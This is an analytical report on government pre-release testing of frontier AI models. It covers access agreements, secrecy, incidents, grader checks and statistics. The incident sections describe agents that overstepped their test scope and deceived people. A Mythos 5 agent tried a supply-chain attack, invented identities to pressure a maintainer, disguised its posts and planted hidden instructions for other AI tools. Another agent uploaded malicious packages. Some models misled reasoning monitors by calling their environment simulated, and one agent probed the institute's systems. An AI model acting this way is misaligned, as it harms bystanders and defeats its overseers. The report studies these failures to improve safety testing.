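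These choices deliberately make the safeguards look weaker than an ordinary novice would find them. Underestimating safeguards is safer than overestimating them, but the paper acknowledges that overly cautious tests can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Testers' skill also complicates comparisons over time. AISI's 40-fold figure comes from one pair of systems, six months apart. If its experts had become more skilled in that time, they would have beaten the second system faster than they could have six months earlier, and the figure would understate how much the safeguards had improved. An evaluator could check this by giving the older system to new testers, or by having the same people attack both systems in random order.

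### How developers used the findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its results with developers partly so that they can fix the weaknesses it finds. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives this as one of two purposes, along with informing governments about risk. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings help companies decide how to deploy their models.

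In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with government researchers in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), respectively. CyberScoop reported that the researchers had found a range of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Anthropic wrote that the findings had helped it strengthen its tools against malicious use, and NIST said that both companies had described concrete security improvements.

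This is good evidence that the tests led to repairs, but weaker evidence of how much safer the systems became, because the companies and institutes were describing their own work. A retest with new attacks would show more. If testers report 20 jailbreaks and the developer blocks exactly those 20, rerunning them gives a perfect score even if new jailbreaks are as easy to find as before. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by having the developer learn from the testers' attacks only through its routine repairs, as it would from any other user's attacks. A government evaluator that gives the developer every attack it finds has to obtain new ones before it can measure the improvement.

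## How a round of tests is run securely

In a pre-release round, an evaluator has to prevent leaks of both the unreleased model, which often has its protections off, and the secret tasks meant to bring out its most harmful abilities. Since the summer of 2026, evaluators have also had to worry about what the model does to other people during the test.

### From agreement to report

The round starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer, because neither AISI nor the American centre can demand access to a model. The two sides have to settle which versions the evaluator gets, for how long, and how much each may see of the other's work.

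In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the access it needs. It wants both the version of the model the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It wants to switch the safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and for the developer's own test results, so that it can check its results against them. If the developer's staff get the model to solve 60% of a set of tasks and AISI manages only 40% on similar ones, AISI's prompts or tools are probably the reason.

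Developers have granted much of this. In September 2025 AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

AISI's staff write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before the model arrives, so nobody has to design a test in a hurry. AISI has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. That would give it more time, but small differences between the models can change the results. In the persuasion experiments, two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of their later training.

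Testing then goes through up to three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

| Tier | What it involves | When AISI uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | Prompts and attacks made for this model, some expert red teaming | When tier 1 suggests a relevant rise in a worrying capability | 1–2 weeks |
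| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes uplift studies | After a large jump in capability or worrying tier 2 results | Several weeks |

AISI reports its findings to the developer, ideally before release, so that the company can still make changes. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI publishes its results later, if at all. It published unusually quickly for Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

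### Do the three tiers still apply?

In 2024 AISI called the tiers a pilot and a work in progress, and it hasn't said in later publications whether it kept them. It probably still starts with light testing and tests more where something looks wrong. In 2026, for example, it released optstop, a tool that runs a test until the estimate is precise enough.

These durations seem less reliable now that automated tests have become much longer. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten attempts of that length would take almost 18 days in sequence. AISI could run them in parallel in a few days, but someone would still have to read the logs.

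A weakness of the tiers, which AISI itself pointed out, is that a false negative in tier 1 ends the search, because a model gets the deeper tests only if the quick ones raise concern. If, for example, the three tiers would detect a dangerous new ability 80%, 90% and 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the sequence detects it only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of the time, less often than any tier used alone. Setting a low bar for moving to the next tier reduces this problem, but experts then spend more time testing harmless models.

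### What each side keeps secret

A developer has to trust the AI Security Institute (AISI) to keep secret an unreleased model's existence, its abilities and perhaps its launch date. AISI therefore uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release exercise. It also divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, who see only the information they need for their work. For example, a chemist who grades answers may not need to know which company's model wrote them.

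AISI has its own secrets, including its tasks and its methods for drawing out harmful abilities and removing safeguards. The strongest models usually run on the developer's computers, so AISI's questions pass through those machines. AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log this traffic, and it doesn't reveal its full testing methods to them.

If developers saw the tests, they could train to them, even by accident. But a developer that receives only a score can't do much with it. AISI has said it needs to work out with companies how much to share so that they can trust and act on the results.

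A promise not to log reduces safety because the developer is less able to notice when its model misbehaves in someone else's test. OpenAI learned of the July 2026 incident from AISI six days after AISI discovered it. It is not publicly known whether a promise not to log was in force that week.

The model under test can also be a source of leaks, and code names are of little use if it can work out where it is. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

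### What outsiders can't check

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, both from late 2024. AISI has since published results, mostly on cyber skills, for several named models, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. For most of the others, the public cannot know what AISI found or whether the tests were any good. The American centre is even harder to assess. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the centre would apply when it announced its new testing agreements in May 2026.

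There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, because a published task soon stops being a useful test and some would help an attacker. But AISI could say which version of a model it tested, for how many days, which safeguards were off and what the developer changed afterwards, without revealing any tasks. Its report on the July incident included such details, down to the number of runs for the two main models, so it can evidently publish them when it wants to.

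Software may eventually let some outsiders check a test without seeing it. On 27 March 2026 the American centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for organisations to compute together without sharing their data. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous evaluation even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The work will use PySyft, OpenMined's main tool, which lets one organisation analyse material held by another without taking a copy.

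If a developer won't hand over its model and a government won't hand over its questions, they could in principle run the test in an environment that neither can look into. Each would receive only the score, and nobody would have to rely on a promise about logs. An auditor could then have the same test rerun to confirm the score.

So far this is a research project, which NIST expects to inform voluntary standards. Its examples include measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, so the first uses may have little to do with weapons. A score alone also leaves out a lot. In July 2026, for example, a program that recorded only whether agents had captured the flag would have missed everything important.

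### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had been trying to plant malicious code in real software.

In a routine test, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people, organisations or services.

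| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. The runs were isolated from AISI's other systems but affected one another through the open internet, so this rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would go out of bounds elsewhere. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another company's agent had left in public.

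Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt at a supply-chain attack, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into software that other people install. The agent researched an open-source project's maintainers, proposed a harmful change, and invented several identities to press one maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change.

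The agent also sent files and messages to real people and left hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might pick them up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent mistook two developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet address records.

Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. It found no resulting real-world harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. For example, one member of the public opened the suspicious code in a protected environment, but someone less careful might have run it without protection.

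#### Why it happened

The task was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the range only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models to break the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had what they needed.

OpenAI writes that the instructions also didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet, although they listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told this.

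The most important cause is probably that AISI, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider open internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models. The sandbox was designed to protect the institute's own systems, so it did not protect outsiders such as a software maintainer on GitHub. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox, which is true and matters for the institute's own security.

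The agent's beliefs are still in dispute. AISI couldn't say whether, or when, the agent understood that it was acting on real people. AISI arranged for METR to review the incident independently, and on 23 October AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

### What AISI changed

In its incident report, AISI promised three changes. Its cyber ranges would get the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had, and staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. AISI would also monitor each test as it ran, with the ability to block an agent that went out of bounds. Finally, it would redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond what it is allowed to do, and check that every task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October AISI published an update on the changes it had made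 and the work that remained.

Live monitoring may be the hardest of the three. In a cyber test, the agent is meant to act like an attacker, so a monitor that looks for attacks will raise alarms constantly. The destination of the traffic is probably a better signal than its content. The July agent was detected because it used Tor.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by what the model writes there. When Anthropic ran some of these monitors on the records of a separate incident with Mythos 5, they missed it because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

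AISI also began to study the behaviour in simulations, where it could do no damage. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A model may notice that such a test is simulated, which casts doubt on the results. Anthropic ran into this problem when it simulated its own incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in the simulation less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. A simulated test can still show that a new model is more reckless than an old one under the same conditions, and AISI used it for this comparison.

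On 16 October the American centre, the National Security Agency and the cyber-security agency CISA published similar precautions as ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several of them. Agents should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should plant "canaries", markers that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its bounds, and decide beforehand when to shut a test down. After an incident, they should resume testing only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk.

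Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, but after the incidents of 2026 some in the industry discussed deliberately putting cyber tests online, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. Limiting access to an approved list of addresses is a sensible compromise if agents mainly need to download tools. It works less well for tests of how a model researches a target, where the evaluator would have to build a convincing imitation of the websites involved.

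### When a supplier configures the environment

AISI set up its July test itself and deliberately gave the models internet access. In a second group of incidents, an outside supplier ran the environment and nobody had meant the models to be online.

The supplier, Irregular, had written cyber tests for the British government under its old name, Pattern Labs, but these incidents happened in its work for AI developers. In one scenario, a model had to help a malicious employee of an invented company get into a database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the invented company's name matched a real domain, which a background check had missed. Because the environment was connected to the internet, several models attacked the real site, and some reached its production database.

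Anthropic has described four incidents in environments built by a single partner, which it doesn't name. OpenAI names Irregular in its account, and Irregular says all its customers' disclosures stem from the same issue. Insurance Journal reports that a test environment also gave a model from Meta access to real systems by mistake. Irregular says only that the problem affected "a few" customers.

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

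Incidents like these are rare in any one run and hard to find afterwards. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. But a round involves at least thousands of simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a round of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. Anthropic first searched some 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later learned that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. A search of 481 million more varied transcripts then found nothing else as bad.

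#### Who is responsible?

Irregular accepts that the fault was in its environment. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. It also promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's settings with customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings", which suggests that it and its customers sometimes had different settings in mind. The models were told that there was no internet access, and somebody should have checked this.

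The developer could have checked the containment itself. The supplier is responsible for building the environment correctly, but an open connection is much less dangerous if the model inside still has its safeguards. Because the developer decides to remove them, it has good reason to verify the containment before the test begins. Trying to open a public web page from inside the environment takes a few minutes, though this would have to be repeated for each configuration because suppliers change the settings between experiments.

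Both developers seem to have drawn this conclusion. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it handles requests for internet access, and when to stop a test.

Existing contracts don't help much when a fault comes to light months later. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to find out whether its own tests used the faulty configuration. To make that possible, the supplier has to record which version of the environment each test used. The customer also needs this record to interpret its results, because if a model reached the internet during a test, its score may not mean what the report says.

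The same reasoning applies to a government that buys its ranges. AISI puts its own agent into a supplier's network, often with the safeguards off, so it is in the developer's position and should check the network itself. This is still difficult, as the Zero Energy range shows. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its architecture. Even so, Help Net Security reports that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. No outsider was at risk this time, but the test was easier than its designers had intended.

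### Access that others can withdraw

Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator's access to models can also depend on governments other than its own. In a letter published in September 2026, for example, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In April, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview.

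On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from British testers until American authorities had examined them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Politico, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official justified it by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

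According to that account, the White House wanted to review models first, not to exclude Britain permanently. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes it the same way. The order still matters a great deal. If a developer has a model ready four weeks before release and the American review takes three, AISI has one week left. On its 2024 timings, that is enough for the light tests and perhaps a hurried attempt at the standard ones. After release, AISI can use the model like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on, so it can test the safeguards but not the model's full capability.

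The American position has some justification. A government may want to know what a model can do before sharing it abroad, and NIST describes the American centre as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. But that centre has roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, so if it goes first, the speed of testing depends on the smaller team.

The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, so it is hard to say how much testing the dispute prevented. Narayan was confident about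 access to the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The results from Zero Energy, published on 1 December, are the best evidence that access has resumed. OpenAI says in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI examined a pre-release version of its GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run, though AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. When the results came out, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, with stricter protections than the version AISI tested. According to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), AISI also plans to run other companies' models on the range, if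 those companies agree to supply them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers. AISI already does some work that doesn't need a developer's permission, such as testing open-weight models like Kimi K3 once they are public and surveying how people use chatbots. But it still relies on developers for early access to the strongest closed models without their safeguards. A British law could require companies to provide this access as a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer facing both that law and a conflicting request from the White House might release its model in Britain later, or not at all.

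## How tasks, graders and statistics are checked

A score can be wrong because the task is broken, the grader is too generous, or the evaluator ran the model too few times. Evaluators check the tasks first, since no grader or statistical method can fix a task that has no solution.

### Checking the tasks

A second expert can find many faults by answering a question before seeing the writer's solution. If her answer differs, either she is wrong or the question is unclear, and she and the writer have to find out which. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe two typical faults. In the first, the marking guidance requires at least two of five items, but the question doesn't ask for two. In the second, the question asks only for the name of the British prime minister, but the guidance also mentions when he was elected, so an automatic grader may mark down an answer that gives just the name.

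Britain's suppliers deliver a working solution with each cyber task to prove that it can be solved, but a later change to the network can break the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying, even running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but evaluators have good reason to rerun the solution just before each round, with the same permissions the model will have.

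The next check is for leaked answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen ask whether a simple internet search would answer the question, and whether the question and its answer already appear in models' training data. The second is hard to determine because developers rarely publish that data. Evaluators can get indirect evidence by writing a new version of each question with the same difficulty but different details. If a model gets 80% of the originals right but only 55% of the new versions, the originals were probably in its training data.

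AISI divides its questions into three sets to keep tuning separate from scoring. It uses one for worked examples in the prompt, another to find which prompts and tools work best, and the last to calculate the reported score.

For example, suppose a model has an even chance of getting any question right, whichever prompt it receives. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 25 questions, the scores will scatter around 50%, and the best will typically be near 69% by luck alone. On fresh questions, that same prompt will score about 50%. Without the separate set, the evaluator would report a score about 19 points too high.

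### Choosing the people for comparison

A human baseline depends on the skill, time, tools and pay of the people who take the test. Suppose experts with an hour and a web browser score 50% on a question set, while novices with ten minutes and no browser score 20%. A model that scores 40% falls between the two groups, so an evaluator could truthfully report that it scored above or below a human baseline.

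Evaluators should use the risk model to choose which comparison to make. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also found it very helpful to agree on the details of the baseline with the people who will use the results. If officials would not worry about a model that beats hurried novices, they should say so before evaluators pay for that baseline.

Evaluators need to choose the tools participants can use as carefully as they choose the participants. If the experts can search the web and the model can't, officials learn little from the comparison about a user who has both the model and the web. Pay affects how hard people try, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether to check that participants are paying attention. AISI has had fewer problems with people it has worked with for a long time. But regular participants get used to the format, so they may do better than equally skilled people who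 have never seen it.

The number of experts also affects how reliable the comparison is. If individual experts' scores typically vary by 15 percentage points around their average, the margin of error on that average is about 11 points either way with ten experts and about 5 with 40. A claim that a model beats experts by 8 points would be reasonable with 40 experts but weak with ten, however many questions were in the test.

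### When the grader and the expert disagree

The simplest way to check an automatic grader is to count how often it agrees with an expert, but this can be misleading. If an expert fails 95% of the answers, a program that fails every answer without reading it will give the same grade as she does 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

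Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the program that fails everything gets 0.

Suppose an expert and an automatic grader both mark 200 answers.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 90 | 20 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 80 |

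The grader and the expert agree on 170 of the 200 answers, or 0.85. The grader passes 55% and the expert 50%, so they would agree on half the answers by chance (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.70, which many researchers would accept. Yet the grader overstates the pass rate by 5 points, because it wrongly passes twice as many answers as it wrongly fails. Kappa reflects how often the two disagree, but it doesn't show whether their disagreements cancel out in the pass rate.

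The size of this bias also changes with the model. In the example, the grader passes 20% of the answers that the expert fails, and 90% of those that she passes. If the expert would pass a share *p* of a model's answers, the grader will pass

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

A model that gets everything wrong would score 20%, and one that gets 90% right would score 83%. The same grader scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, so a true gap of 50 points between two models shrinks to 35 points.

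Real graders may also make different mistakes on different models, so a grader that worked on one model needs checking on the next. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, AISI typically asks experts to grade 50 of its answers for each question set. That sample is large enough to identify a grader that makes large errors, but too small to detect a bias of 5 points, because with disagreements like those in the table, the margin of error on the estimated bias is about 11 points either way.

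AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits ordered grades. Alpha treats confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller error than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report typical values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets, depending on whose answers the grader is marking. They improved the grader mostly by rewriting its instructions, and to a lesser extent by grading each answer several times and taking the most common grade.

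Experts also make mistakes. If two experts often disagree about the same answers, the guidance may be vague or one of them may be careless. In either case, agreement with one of the experts is a poor target for an automated grader.

#### Favouritism and correction

AISI's *LLM judges on trial* reports that some studies suggest language models give higher grades to models from their own family, to longer answers and to certain styles. Earlier, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that AISI's graders favoured their own answers. They contrast this result with research on more subjective grading, so detailed rubrics may explain the difference.

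*LLM judges on trial* describes a way to check the grader and score the tested model in one analysis. A simplified version is

log(odds of a pass) = *a* + *b* × (machine grader) + *c* × (machine grader from the model's own family).

Each term in brackets is 1 when its description applies and 0 when it doesn't. In the table above, the odds of a pass are 1 to 1 with the expert and 11 to 9 with the machine, so *b* is about 0.2. If *c* is clearly above zero, the machine favours models related to it.

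An evaluator can also use the experts' grades to correct the machine's. Suppose the machine passes 55% of another 2,000 answers, and its pass rate on the 200 answers in the table was 5 points higher than the experts'. The corrected estimate is 50%, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, including the uncertainty in the correction. Treating the 2,000 machine grades as correct would understate the margin at about 2 points, while using the 200 expert grades alone would give about 7.

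The 2,000 machine grades add little precision when they match the expert's grades only 85% of the time. If they matched 95% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the margin of error would fall to about 4 points. Improving the grader can therefore reduce the margin more than collecting thousands more answers.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides software for corrections of this kind and describes statistics on raw machine grades as the status quo in AI evaluation. It leaves open whether people would consider a well-calculated margin of error when making decisions.

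### What ten runs can show

Even with a perfect grader, results vary by chance. In May 2026 AISI reported that the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to conclude that Mythos Preview is twice as good.

A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For *n* runs and an observed success rate *p*, the 95% interval is

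[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. Three successes in ten give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so the models could be equally good. If they were, and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three successes would appear about 37% of the time.

Ten runs of each model can distinguish two models only if the difference is very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 42 runs of each model. AISI estimated that a range attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600, which a government can afford. The time available before a release is probably the tighter limit, especially when one attempt takes many hours.

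*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap, and adding runs until the intervals reach a width the evaluator chose in advance. The first rule is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level, which can find a difference even when two 95% intervals overlap slightly. This strictness protects against false claims about which model is best, but an evaluator looking for a rise in a dangerous ability may care more about the rises the rule would miss.

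The advice on adding runs is easier to accept, and AISI's tool optstop works similarly. Evaluators should stop because the estimate is precise, not because they like it. If they stop as soon as a model's score falls below a threshold, they will clear some models whose scores were low only by chance.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend using probabilities instead of a simple yes or no for results close to a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25% correct answers and a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. If every true success rate was equally likely before the test, there is about a 71% chance that the model's true rate exceeds 25%. Officials can then decide how high that chance has to be before somebody acts. For a severe danger, a chance well below 50% might reasonably be enough.

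### Repeated runs and HiBayES

Running one task many times shows how reliably a model does that task, but gives much less evidence of how well it performs across the field the task comes from.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of ten web-hacking tasks. The model solves six of the tasks every time and the other four never, so it succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. The Wilson interval for 60 in 100 is about 50% to 69%, which is too narrow for web hacking in general because the nine extra runs of each task only repeated the first result. The evaluator should count six successes in ten tasks, which again gives an interval of 31% to 83%.

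Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the runs of a task resemble each other with a correlation of 0.5, then 100 runs spread over ten tasks are worth about

100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

independent ones. The evaluator would learn more from 100 different tasks, but each has to be written, solved and reviewed, while another run costs only computing time.

HiBayES, AISI's statistical method and software, accounts for how evaluation results are nested. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains such as web hacking, and subdomains to domains such as cyber offence. Luettgau and colleagues fit all the levels together and estimate how much the results vary at each. If results differ a lot between tasks in a domain, the method gives a wide uncertainty range for that domain, even if evaluators ran each task many times.

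It also lets results from one group inform the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simplified version uses

estimate = *w* × (the group's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the overall average),

where *w* rises with the amount of data. Suppose *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + 10) for a group with *n* attempts, and the overall average is 30%. A group in which the model solved 4 of 5 has a raw score of 80% and an estimate of 47%. If the model had solved 160 of 200, the raw score would again be 80% but the estimate would be 78%. A few lucky successes therefore have little effect, while a large body of results stands almost unchanged. HiBayES makes the adjustment on the scale of log odds and learns from the data how strongly to pool.

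In one demonstration by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions. That average would be right only if users also asked reasoning questions five times as often. HiBayES estimated the overall ability to be halfway between the two domains, with a wide range around it.

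The paper also analyses four models on GAIA, a public test of agents, with ten repeats per task. Many tasks were either always or never solved by a given model, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistical methods. AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the work, says that the method handled these tasks and showed that more reasoning effort improved some models.

#### Objections to pooling

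Pooling could hide a real danger. The 4 successes in 5 might be the first sign that a model has one unusual and harmful skill, and models' cyber skills are known to be uneven. A pooled estimate of 47% looks much less alarming than the raw 80%. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the raw results next to the estimates and running more attempts wherever the two differ a lot.

Critics of Bayesian methods also object that someone has to choose the starting assumptions, such as how likely each score was before the test. Luettgau and colleagues reply that these choices are at least written down, so others can dispute them. This is a good reply when there is plenty of data, because different reasonable assumptions then lead to much the same result. With only ten runs, the choice can matter, and an evaluator should show the result under more than one set of assumptions.

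I am more wary of their rule for deciding that two models are equally good, which applies when the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. A model with 3 successes in 10 runs has an interval of 11% to 60%. A model with 500 in 1,000 has an interval of 47% to 53%, which fits inside. The models therefore count as equal under this rule, although the first had too few runs to tell whether they are.

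Later work supports the main idea. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods which ignore the nesting give biased estimates and can produce false differences between models. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a common method that resamples whole groups of results. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* addresses a similar problem, in which questions are near copies of one another. Grouping prompts by meaning before estimating performance reduced the average error by 4% to 73% in tests of resistance to attacks.

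### Elicitation and preregistration

A precise score can still be too low if the evaluator didn't draw out the model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtains and the score a determined user could reach with the same model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute tried to narrow this gap with better prompts and settings, extra training, scaffolds and ways around the safeguards. It said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the limit of what a model can do.

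Ideally, an evaluator would repeat the work for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. But AISI did it once, using every technique that seemed likely to help, so the result estimates what a highly skilled user could achieve, not a novice's chances of success.

Unequal tuning effort can also distort comparisons between models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that each model needs its own tuning, and they spend more time on unfamiliar models. Suppose a week of work raises model A from 50% to 62%, while a day raises model B from 55% to 58%. A now looks stronger, but B might have reached 65% with another six days. Readers can see this problem if the report gives the hours spent on each model. AISI later published a protocol for elicitation experiments, in 2025.

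Preregistration, which here means writing down the main comparison beforehand, limits evaluators' freedom to feature whichever result turns out to be interesting. An evaluator who compares two equally good models on 20 separate measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

AISI's plans cover the background and risk models, the tasks, baselines and scoring, the analysis, the rules for elicitation, and the general form of the claims. They leave out the final prompts and settings, because nobody can know which ones suit a model before trying them. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while the design can still change. This process is weaker than registration in medicine, where researchers enter their plans in a public registry. Outsiders have to trust that AISI followed its plan. However, AISI could publish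 a dated plan, with the sensitive parts removed, once the model is on sale.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a run. Evaluators read failed runs to find out whether the model lacked a skill, refused the task, or was given a broken tool. They also have to read successful runs to catch cheating.

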